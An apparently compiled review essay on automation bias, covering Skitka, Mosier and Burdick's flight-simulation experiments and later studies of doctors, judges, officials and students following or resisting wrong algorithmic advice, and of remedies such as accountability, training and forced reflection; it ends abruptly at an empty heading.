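# Skitka's automation bias findings and research on overreliance on AI advice

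## What did Skitka, Mosier and Burdick find?

Automation bias is the use of an automated aid's output as a shortcut, instead of looking for and weighing other information. For example, a pilot might assume the engines are healthy because the warning panel shows no alerts, and stop reading the engine gauges. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied automation bias in flight simulations during the 1990s, and researchers still use their terms when they study why people accept bad advice from AI systems.

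Skitka was a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, Mosier was at San Francisco State University, and Burdick was at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, which backed the research. Human error contributes to many aviation accidents, so the industry and its safety agencies had given more of the work to computers, which by then calculated fuel-efficient routes, navigated and monitored for faults. In *Automation*, the final report on the NASA agreement, Skitka raised the possibility that aids meant to remove human error would create new kinds of it.

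In 1992, Mosier and two other researchers tested pilots in a simulated engine fire. Some pilots used an electronic checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) recount in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that three quarters of these pilots shut down that engine, compared with one quarter of those who used a traditional checklist.

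Skitka's group sorted the mistakes into two kinds. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, a pilot flying on autopilot hears no alert and overlooks a slow drift in altitude that the altimeter shows. A commission error is following the aid's wrong advice without checking it, or despite available information that contradicts it, as when a pilot sees a fire warning and shuts down an engine whose gauges all read normal. These errors count as automation bias only if the person had access to contrary evidence, a condition that Jovchevski and colleagues treat as part of the concept.

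### Eighty students and an imperfect aid

The best-known experiment is in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), which followed several years of related work. The experiment presented the same events to people with and without an aid, which the earlier studies had not done.

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol for their own aircraft lined up with a moving target, a continuous task that took most of their attention. A map showed the aircraft passing red and blue triangles, and at each one the student had to press the button for the matching radio frequency. Students also had to watch four gauges that occasionally moved from their normal range into a red zone. When a gauge went red, the student had to press its button, or a reset button if three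 went red together, within ten seconds, before the gauges returned to normal on their own. There were 100 events across the eight flights.

Half the students also had an "Automated Monitoring Aid", which announced events on the screen and recommended how to respond. It was right on 88 of the 100 events, failed to announce six that needed a response, and displayed a wrong directive on the other six. The experimenters told the students in advance that the aid was not completely reliable and that the gauges and map were always right.

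Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unflagged events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided group therefore caught 59% of these events and the unaided group 97%. The discussion in Skitka's report gives 65% for the aided group, which does not fit the report's own average. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Only one student resisted all six, and 23% followed every one. There is no comparable figure for the unaided group because they had no directives to follow.

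Students could underestimate the aid and still rely on it to do the monitoring. The aid was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in its directives, but on average they put both figures at about 81 or 82%. The students who made the most errors tended to agree that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map (the correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors).

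The aided and unaided groups rated the tasks equally difficult and reported the same effort. The aided group's joystick tracking was not significantly better, so there is no sign that any attention they withdrew from the gauges went into flying the aircraft.

### When does an imperfect aid stop paying?

In the abstract of the published article, Skitka and colleagues wrote that unaided participants "out-performed" the aided ones "on a monitoring task". Yet the aided group had the higher total, 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. Both statements are true. The abstract's claim holds for the events that the aid failed to flag, while the total mostly reflects the 88 events on which the aid was right. The average numbers of correct responses break down like this:

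| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid failed to flag | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 with a wrong directive | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The "about 6" is an inference: it is what remains of the unaided total after subtracting the other two rows.

From these figures one can work out how often an aid of this kind may fail before it does more harm than good. When it was right, it added 11.18 correct responses over 88 events, or about 0.127 per event. When it was wrong, it cost 6.18 correct responses over 12 events, or about 0.515 per event. One failure therefore wipes out the gain from about four successes. If *p* is the share of events on which the aid fails, it is worth having as long as

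0.127 × (1 − *p*) > 0.515 × *p*

which holds while *p* is below about 0.20. The students' aid failed on 12% of events, comfortably inside the limit. An aid that failed on a quarter of them would have left people worse off than no aid at all.

The 20% limit should not be generalized far beyond this experiment. It is based on an even split of failures between silences and wrong directives. Wrong directives did more damage, so the limit would drop to about 16% if every failure were a wrong directive and rise to about 25% if every failure were a silence. The calculation is also based on the assumption that people without the aid would make no errors on the wrong-directive events. It mixes two ways of scoring, because any button press, even the wrong one, counted as noticing an unflagged event. It also gives all events equal weight, although pilots would consider some more important than others.

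People would probably behave differently with a worse aid, so the assumption that they would not is the weakest one here. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, ran a different simulation in which an aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. Nine of the 44 participants who had never seen it fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had already seen one failure. People who often see an aid fail are likely to check it more. Such an aid might therefore do less harm than the sum predicts, and less than an aid that fails just rarely enough for people to stop checking.

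### Airline pilots

Unlike undergraduates at a desktop computer, airline pilots have professional habits to fall back on, and the team had already tested them in a study published in 1998. According to the trade outlet Aviation Today, the pilots made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. They made omission errors on 55% of the opportunities.

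Every pilot made the commission error, shutting down the engine after the alerting system falsely indicated a fire during the flight. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Yet on a questionnaire after the flight, the pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Sixty-seven percent of them also remembered seeing at least one confirming signal, though the simulator had shown none.

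The study of pilots had no group flying without the automation, so the 55% cannot be compared with an unaided rate, and any pilot might have missed some of those events. Jovchevski and colleagues note that the more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. The false memories are the most suggestive result. The alert may have led pilots to see what they expected, or they may have constructed the memories afterwards to make sense of having shut down an engine. A questionnaire given after landing cannot distinguish between these explanations.

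### Failing to look, or looking and deferring

The team also tried remedies, including accountability, training and a second crew member. Which remedy should work depends on why people follow an instruction that their instruments contradict. They may never look at the instruments, or they may see the conflict and give the computer's instruction more weight. More prominent gauges might help in the first case but would do little in the second.

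In an interview with Aviation Today, Skitka offered explanations for both possibilities. She said that people take shortcuts, and that they slack off and feel less responsible when they share a task, with the computer counting as a teammate. All of these would stop people checking the gauges. But she also suggested that people treat computers as authorities and obey them, which could happen even when they can see the gauges. The 1999 experiment could not settle the matter because it recorded which buttons the students pressed but not where they looked.

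So Skitka removed the need to check the gauges by giving participants the readings in a story. Seventy students read that they were piloting a twin-engine airliner when they heard a loud bang, the aircraft began to handle badly, and they smelled smoke. A computer message reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down under 18 sets of conditions, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges (50, 80 or 90% for each) and whether the nearest airport was close or far. Following the computer scored +1 and following the gauges scored −1. Because each source was the more reliable one equally often, a student who considered only reliability would average zero.

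The average was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it, whether it was the computer or the gauges. Skitka concluded that people do not discount contrary evidence once they see it, and that the commission errors in the simulator came mainly from failing to check.

That reading is reasonable but indirect. The students had no joystick to manage and no time pressure, and they were given each source's reliability as a percentage, which made it easy to pick the larger number. Individual scores also clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so one group leaned towards the gauges and another towards the computer, and the two cancelled out in the average.

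Two further scenarios repeated the test with a car and a nuclear power plant. The 69 students in the car study averaged −0.01 and the 61 in the nuclear study averaged 0.04, so, as in the first scenario, neither group showed an overall preference for the computer. The new scenarios also raised another possible explanation for commission errors. In the airliner scenario, both sources indicated that action was needed, but on different engines. In the new ones, one source indicated that action was needed (stop the car, shut down the reactor) and the other indicated that nothing was wrong, and Skitka varied which source indicated the need for action.

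People tended to follow whichever source called for action. In the nuclear study, the average was +0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated one. These opposite results cancelled out, so the overall average was near zero. Students leaned most strongly towards shutting the reactor down when leaving it running might release radioactivity. In the car study, they tended to pull over in a safe neighbourhood, even when it was the less reliable source that indicated they should, but showed no such tendency in a dangerous one.

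Skitka pointed out that the aid's directives in the flight simulations always called for doing something, while the gauges generally implied doing nothing or doing something else. Some of the 3.92 commission errors in the 1999 result may therefore come from a preference for acting when in doubt, and would have occurred even if a human colleague or a blinking light had prompted them. The scenario studies cannot show how many. Skitka recommended testing for the action bias in a proper simulation. This objection doesn't apply to omission errors, since people made them by doing nothing, and the experiment compared them directly with an unaided group.

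Other evidence indicates that some people do defer to computers. Jovchevski and colleagues describe earlier work by Skitka's group in which a belief in the superior judgement of computers strongly predicted whether people followed recommendations that contradicted easily available information. In a later study, such beliefs were only weakly linked to commission errors, and the group argued that effort and vigilance matter more when information is harder to obtain. Yet in the airliner scenario, where checking took no effort, participants showed no preference for the computer. The two camps may explain this, since a group can have no preference on average while its members differ, and beliefs about computers could be part of what divides them.

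### Looking without seeing

Eleven years after the student experiment, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, moved the explanation towards attention. It brought together research on automation bias and research on complacency, which had mostly been separate. Complacency means that people monitor an automated process less than they should. It appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in both novices and experts, and found that simple practice does not cure it. They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both, with people looking less at whatever the machine seems to be handling.

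The 1999 experiment fits this explanation quite well, since its students had a continuous joystick task. But if their attention had moved from the gauges to the joystick, their tracking should have improved, and it did not measurably improve. Jovchevski and colleagues also point to a review that found automation bias in people with only one task, so competition between tasks cannot be the whole cause.

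The attention account adds a third possibility besides failing to look and choosing to defer. A person can look straight at the contrary evidence and not take it in. Manzey and colleagues tested this with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Engineering students dealt with faults in the oxygen and nitrogen supply, and an aid offered a diagnosis of each fault. The readings that would confirm or refute the diagnosis stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, and then showed for ten seconds. This let the software record every reading each student opened, which the flight simulations had not done.

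In the first experiment, 18 students followed a wrong diagnosis. Eleven of them had opened all the readings they needed to check it, so failing to look doesn't fully explain the errors. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent much longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it worked at their usual speed.

In the second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the eleven students who accepted it, six had not checked all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four recalled a normal nitrogen flow, which the aid's diagnosis implied, when the flow was much lower. The last student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway,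 and could not clearly explain why. Among the 77 who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings, so ordinary forgetting is unlikely to explain the recall errors among those who accepted it.

Eleven people is a small sample. These students had also been trained to cross-check the aid and kept doing so, opening more than 90% of the readings they needed on average. Skitka's students were probably more likely to simply not look. Still, the three who remembered a normal nitrogen flow somewhat resemble the pilots who remembered signs of a fire that never appeared. In the nitrogen study, the researchers had a log of what was on the screen and questioned the students within moments, so it is less likely that the students invented the memory afterward.

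Jovchevski and colleagues have since proposed the labels "weak" automation bias for following an aid without consulting the contrary evidence, and "strong" automation bias for following it even after attending to that evidence. They regard the first as a kind of negligence and the second as misplaced deference. The four students who looked at the contrary evidence without registering it do not fit either label well. A log of their clicks would look the same as one from people who had checked properly and agreed with the aid, so an employer or regulator could not tell from such a log whether staff are really checking a machine's advice.

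## Do doctors, judges and officials follow wrong advice from predictive algorithms?

Doctors, judges and officials sometimes follow wrong advice from predictive algorithms, but published error rates range from about 4% to about 80% of decisions. Much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers count. In recent experiments, overreliance means agreeing with an AI's wrong suggestion, and researchers measure it in at least three ways.

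### Three ways to count

The simplest measure is agreement with wrong advice, the share of wrong suggestions that people end up agreeing with. A stricter measure requires people to give their own answer before they see the advice. It counts negative consultations, cases in which a person changes a correct first judgement to a wrong one after seeing the advice. When the answer is a number, researchers can also calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the person moved towards the advice as a share of the distance available:

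weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1.

Suppose three pathologists are estimating what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. The true figure is 20%, which is too low for a genetic test that needs at least 25%. An AI estimates 40%. The task and the 25% threshold come from *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), but the other numbers are invented.

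| | First estimate | Final estimate | Weight of advice | Wrongly accepts the sample | Negative consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% | 30% | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | 30% | 35% | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Carla | 10% | 22% | 0.4 | No | No |

Two of the three agree with the wrong advice, but there is only one negative consultation. Ben had the wrong answer before he saw the AI's figure, so his agreement is weak evidence that the figure influenced him. Carla changed her answer the most, and the AI's bad estimate brought her closer to the truth.

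A control group that gets no advice can correct for people like Ben, because it shows how many would have made the same mistake anyway. Counting negative consultations corrects for them case by case, but it requires people to commit to an answer before they see the advice. That may change how they treat the advice, and in ordinary work they often see it straight away.

Most of these experiments cannot detect omission errors. Participants get a suggestion on every case and have to answer every case, so the experiments never test whether they would notice a problem without a prompt from the aid. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) is an exception. It looked for both omission and commission errors in a simulated prescribing system.

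### Where the 26% comes from

Kate Goddard did much to bring automation bias into research on clinical decision support, meaning software that advises doctors and nurses. She published a systematic review with Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt in 2012, and a version of it appears in her doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012). She found few studies designed to test for automation bias. In most, the researchers had come across it while studying something else, and they rarely reported how often the software was wrong.

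Goddard's review pooled four studies and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26%. The figure is still cited, though Rosbach's team mistakenly credits it to a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera. In three of the studies, clinicians read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without an incorrect computer interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for errors in drug orders that were either computer-generated or handwritten, which is a slightly different comparison.

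Clinicians made the error in 231 of 427 cases (54%) in the computer groups and in 172 of 407 (42%) in the control groups. After weighting the studies, Goddard calculated a risk ratio of 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). This is a 26% relative increase in errors, and the absolute difference was about 12 percentage points. It doesn't mean that clinicians follow wrong advice 26% of the time. The 54% rate alone would also overstate the effect of wrong advice, because most of those errors would probably have happened without it.

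Goddard considered negative consultations, in which a clinician changes a right answer to a wrong one after receiving advice, the clearest measure of automation bias. Four other studies reported them in 6% to 11% of cases. In one, from 1999, doctors went from a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 12% of cases and from right to wrong in 6%. In another, from 2005, clinicians' share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though they abandoned a correct answer in 7% of cases, which was roughly a quarter of the cases they had first answered correctly.

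### Mammograms and tissue samples

The most dramatic figures come from an experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

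Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct BI-RADS category for about 80% of mammograms when the AI suggestion was correct and for 20% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists were right on 81% and 25%, and very experienced radiologists on 82% and 46%. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggested category that was too high.

The researchers did not measure how the radiologists would have done unaided, so these figures do not show falls in accuracy, though they are often described that way. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers acknowledged this. The 80% probably includes help from correct suggestions, and the 20% includes people who would have misread the image anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also points out that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than systems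 in clinical use make. The experiment is good evidence that even very experienced radiologists can be swayed, but it gives no usable estimate of how often this happens in a clinic.

A smaller study did include unaided readings. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The 60 analysed cases included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. Readers caught a median of 71% of these cancers alone and 39% with the tool. Skitka's students made the same kind of omission error when their aid failed to signal an event. Eye-tracking also showed that readers made slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases with the tool (0.44) than without it (0.47).

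False alarms had the opposite effect. On healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, readers were right 39% of the time with the tool and 21% without it. They seem to have been better at dismissing the tool's false alarms than at noticing what it left unmarked. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the study had ten readers, used a test set full of deliberately chosen errors, and always put the aided round second. But a hospital that audited only how staff respond to an AI's positive findings would not detect the more worrying problem, which is staff overlooking what the AI fails to mark.

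### Why pathologists look so much less biased

Rosbach and colleagues, who use the Skitka group's distinction between omission and commission errors, found a much lower rate among pathologists. Their 28 participants, nearly all pathologists and most with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with estimates from a working AI, which was highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on many of the others. They had a ten-second countdown for half the images in each round.

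The AI's advice made estimates more accurate on average. The typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the researchers also checked whether estimates fell on the correct side of one threshold, 25%. In 38 of the 560 aided decisions, about 7%, a participant switched from the correct side to the wrong side along with the AI, while in 29 the advice led to a correction.

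There were 19 negative consultations both with and without time pressure, but the estimates in those cases were further from the truth under time pressure (27.8 percentage points off, compared with 19.4). That comparison is based on few cases with a wide spread. Participants also relied significantly more on the AI's estimates under time pressure, which is better evidence that it had an effect.

This 7% is not directly comparable with the 80% error rate of Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists, so the gap does not show that pathologists are far more resistant to wrong advice. The 7% is a share of all aided decisions, including those on which the AI was right, while the 80% is a share of only the cases with wrong suggestions. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold for five of the 20 images, the 38 negative consultations would be 27% of the 140 decisions on those images. The 7%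 also leaves out people who were wrong from the start, whom the 80% includes.

The 7% may also be too high because no group repeated the estimates without AI. Estimates of tumour-cell percentages are known to vary a lot, so some participants near the threshold would probably have crossed it in the second round anyway.

In both studies, more experienced specialists relied less on the advice. But among the airline pilots Skitka's group tested, those with more experience made more omission errors. One possible explanation is that expertise helps people recognise a bad suggestion but helps little if they have stopped looking for problems.

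These findings don't show whether doctors do better with AI overall. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to mammography screening with or without AI support. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, with no sign that more cancers were surfacing between screenings. The people reading the mammograms may well have followed some wrong advice from the AI, but they still found more cancers with it.

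### Risk scores in court

Judges are harder to study than radiologists because nobody can observe whether a defendant detained before trial would have fled or committed a crime if released. Researchers therefore can't mark every recommendation right or wrong.

Ben Green and Yiling Chen's *Disparate Interactions* (2019) used past cases in which courts had released the defendant and the outcome was known. The 554 participants, recruited online, each read profiles of 25 defendants and predicted how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again before trial. Some also saw an algorithm's risk score. They still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they were poor at judging both their own accuracy and the algorithm's. The scores also tended to raise predictions for black defendants and lower them for white ones. The participants were members of the public whose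 predictions had no effect on anyone's liberty, so the experiment is better evidence of how people combine a score with a case file than of how judges behave.

Field studies suggest that judges often override algorithms' recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined bail decisions and estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information it lacked.

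Eli Ben-Michael, James Greiner and colleagues studied a different algorithm in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), using a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly varied whether the judge received its risk assessment. Receiving the assessment did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and the algorithm on its own would have done worse than the judge. Neither study shows how often judges follow a wrong recommendation, because of the problem of unseen outcomes. Together they make it hard to say in general whether judges should defer more or less, because most judges in the first setting would have done better to override less, while more deference in the second would have made decisions worse.

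### Child welfare and public officials

Some of the best evidence that professionals can resist bad advice came from a software fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that a glitch had caused the system to show miscalculated scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), they compared the displayed scores with the correct ones.

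The screeners did change their behaviour after the tool arrived, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could notice that a score did not fit because they also had the caller's account and the family's records. The comparison was not randomised, and it concerns errors that other information could expose. The same screeners might not catch an error that was also present in the records.

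People may also follow advice selectively, based on stereotypes. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc studied this in the Netherlands in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), giving participants advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first experiment, 605 participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second, 904 participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

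The third experiment, the only one with civil servants, tested 1,345 of them and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after a national scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm to police childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the evidence for selective adherence in this work still comes only from the public.

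### Rejecting correct advice

Ignoring good advice can do as much harm as following bad advice. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice when following it would have been better. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured both mistakes in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university.

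Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave them a recommendation, which might be wrong, and they could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. The researchers put algorithm aversion far higher, at 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for the cadets.

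The aversion figures, which make people look much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, are probably inflated. They are calculated from 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, which match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. The advice was correct in roughly half of those rounds, so an aversion rate of 45% of all rounds would mean that people rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. But the cadets had got 77% of their practice rounds right unaided, so their first answer must often have matched the correct advice. In those cases they had nothing to change, and the count seems to treat them as having rejected the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

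The difference in automation bias looks more reliable. In rounds where the AI's advice was wrong, the rate was 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets after the researchers adjusted for other differences. They suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the gap. Their analysis gives this only limited support, since knowledge of and experience with AI did not predict who made the error. The public also took the test three years earlier than the cadets, and got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice.

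The West Point study is also evidence against the idea that people place special trust in machines. Neither group switched answers significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst, and the Dutch experiments had similar results. Sánchez describes a similar finding among physicians. Wrong advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by about the same amount whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human expert.

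People don't generally give algorithms too much weight either. Moving one's estimate halfway towards advice is reasonable when the advice is independent and about as good as one's own judgement. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and other research in which they moved about 45% of the way towards algorithmic advice. The pathologists in their own study gave the AI's estimate slightly less weight than their own first estimate.

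People therefore seem to be poor at telling when to trust algorithms, but the claim that they generally over-trust them is too broad. Rosbach's pathologists moved their estimates towards the AI's even when it was worse than their own, though they moved less in those cases.

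## Do explanations, forced reflection, training or accountability make people check?

Each of these remedies has worked in at least one experiment, but none works reliably. People who check more do not always make better decisions. Some remedies also seem to make people doubt good advice, which can cancel out the benefit.

### Accountability

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment in which 181 participants used the flight simulation and some were held accountable for their performance. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors, but those held accountable for their speed or joystick tracking did not.

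These results may reflect the specific goals people were given more than accountability itself. People who are told they will answer for accuracy also learn that accuracy matters most, while people who will answer for their tracking have a reason to take their eyes off the gauges. Asking people to aim for accuracy might have worked as well. The improvement among people who answered for overall performance is harder to explain this way, because that instruction did not single out accuracy.

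Airline pilots did not improve when the team imposed accountability on them. They may already have felt as responsible as an instruction could make them. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, describe a similar difficulty in the student experiments. Participants expect to be evaluated, so even the comparison group feels accountable to some extent.

Kupfer's team tested a reminder of responsibility on 93 people, mostly psychology students, who played recruiters. For each of two jobs, participants picked the best five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The researchers had planted three wrong ratings per job. Two applicants who lacked an essential requirement were rated too high, and one was rated too low because the dashboard did not recognise an academic title. Participants could spot these errors only by clicking through from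 the overview to an applicant's details.

One group read that data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would later have to answer questions about their reasoning. Afterwards, they agreed more strongly than the comparison group that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible (3.5 against 2.6 on a five-point scale). But they did not check significantly more, as measured by their logged clicks, and they did not choose better applicants. Staff could similarly assure an employer that they take oversight seriously without changing what they do.

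Kupfer and colleagues suggest that responsibility helps when people must answer for how they decide rather than for the outcome. This does not fit their experiment very well, because they had told the group given responsibility to expect questions about its reasoning.

### Teaching people about the errors

Explaining the two errors to people has had more success, at least with commission errors. In an experiment for NASA, Skitka had 144 students fly four simulated flights, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs. The aid missed six events and gave six wrong directives. The students received one of three kinds of instruction:

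| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid's directives | 3.84 |
| You must check every directive | 3.31 |
| You must check every directive, plus an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to prevent them | 2.59 |

The order to check made no significant difference by itself. Adding the explanation cut commission errors by about a third from the usual level, although these students still followed 43% of the wrong directives. It had no effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across the experiment. This is probably because people can check whenever they receive a directive, but nothing alerts them when an aid misses an event. They can avoid omission errors only by watching the gauges all the time, and knowing about the error does not make that easier.

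A second person did not reduce either error. The co-pilots had to solve multiplication problems while they helped to monitor the flight, so the study did not test a dedicated monitor. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive, right or wrong, also did not help. It gave no clue about which ones most needed checking. Training did not help airline pilots either, in a study the team published in 2001.

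In Kupfer's recruitment experiment, a warning about errors made people check more but did not significantly improve their choices. One group read that similar systems make mistakes and that it was essential to check the ratings. For the first job, they opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed information, compared with 8.3 in the comparison group. For the second, they spent longer reading transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, but the planted errors were not visible there. The warned group picked an average of 4.39 of the five best applicants for each job. The comparison group picked 4.10 for the first job and 4.46 for the second, and neither difference was significant.

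Those averages also left little room for improvement. Kupfer and colleagues still recommend such warnings to improve decisions, partly because the warned participants rated their own decisions more highly. But two of the four questions behind that rating were about checking, namely whether participants had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's ratings unchecked. Participants who opened more pages generally chose better applicants, though this may be because more capable people do both.

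Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, report from three experiments in a medical setting that warnings reduced how much people took on an AI's bias. People may learn more from seeing an aid fail, which seemed to make Manzey's participants more careful, than from being warned.

### Forcing people to think

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think as they decide, for example by having them give their own answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three such designs with ordinary explanations.

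Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals online. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate replacement from lists of about ten options. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. On the other questions, it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

Some participants had no AI. Others immediately saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation, which listed the ingredients it had recognised and gave the carbohydrate saving and flavour match for four substitutes. In a variant, people also saw the AI's confidence level whenever it was uncertain. The forcing designs showed the same explanation, but only after people clicked a button, chose their own answer or waited 30 seconds.

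| | No AI | Explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Agreed with the AI's wrong suggestion | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost when the AI was wrong. But across all questions, people did no better with forcing than with explanations alone. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer asking people for their own answer over making them wait.

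The lack of overall improvement suggests that forcing also made people reject some good suggestions. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions, so

overall accuracy = 0.75 × (accuracy when the AI is right) + 0.25 × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

The table's figures imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient on about 72% of questions with explanations and about 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by about 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. At those rates, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong on more than about 21% of questions. If the AI were wrong on 5%, forcing would lower overall accuracy by nearly four points.

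This is a rough calculation from rounded averages, and the 5-point loss could be due to chance. People might also respond differently to a better AI. Forced reflection could still be worthwhile with a very accurate system if accepting a wrong suggestion did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

Users may not like the forcing designs. Participants rated them as more complex than plain explanations, and when the AI was wrong, participants tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

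Buçinca and colleagues also split the participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best substitute) from 2% to 11% among people high in need for cognition. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. The share of answers with the right ingredient rose more evenly, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing could widen the performance gap between such groups, but the evidence for this is modest because they tested the effect in each group separately and did not directly compare the gains.

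They start from dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and from attempts to reduce bias in medical diagnosis with checklists and pauses. They do not cite Skitka or Mosier, so their agreement with the aviation research counts as fairly independent evidence that people accept machine advice they could have recognised as wrong.

The medical evidence for cognitive forcing is weaker than Buçinca and colleagues imply. They cite two sources for the claim that forcing at the moment of decision improves diagnosis more than education does. One is a 2014 controlled trial by Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues, whose title begins "Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies". The trial is not evidence that forcing works, although it taught the strategies to medical students and so is stronger evidence against teaching them than against building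 them into software.

### Making it cheaper to check

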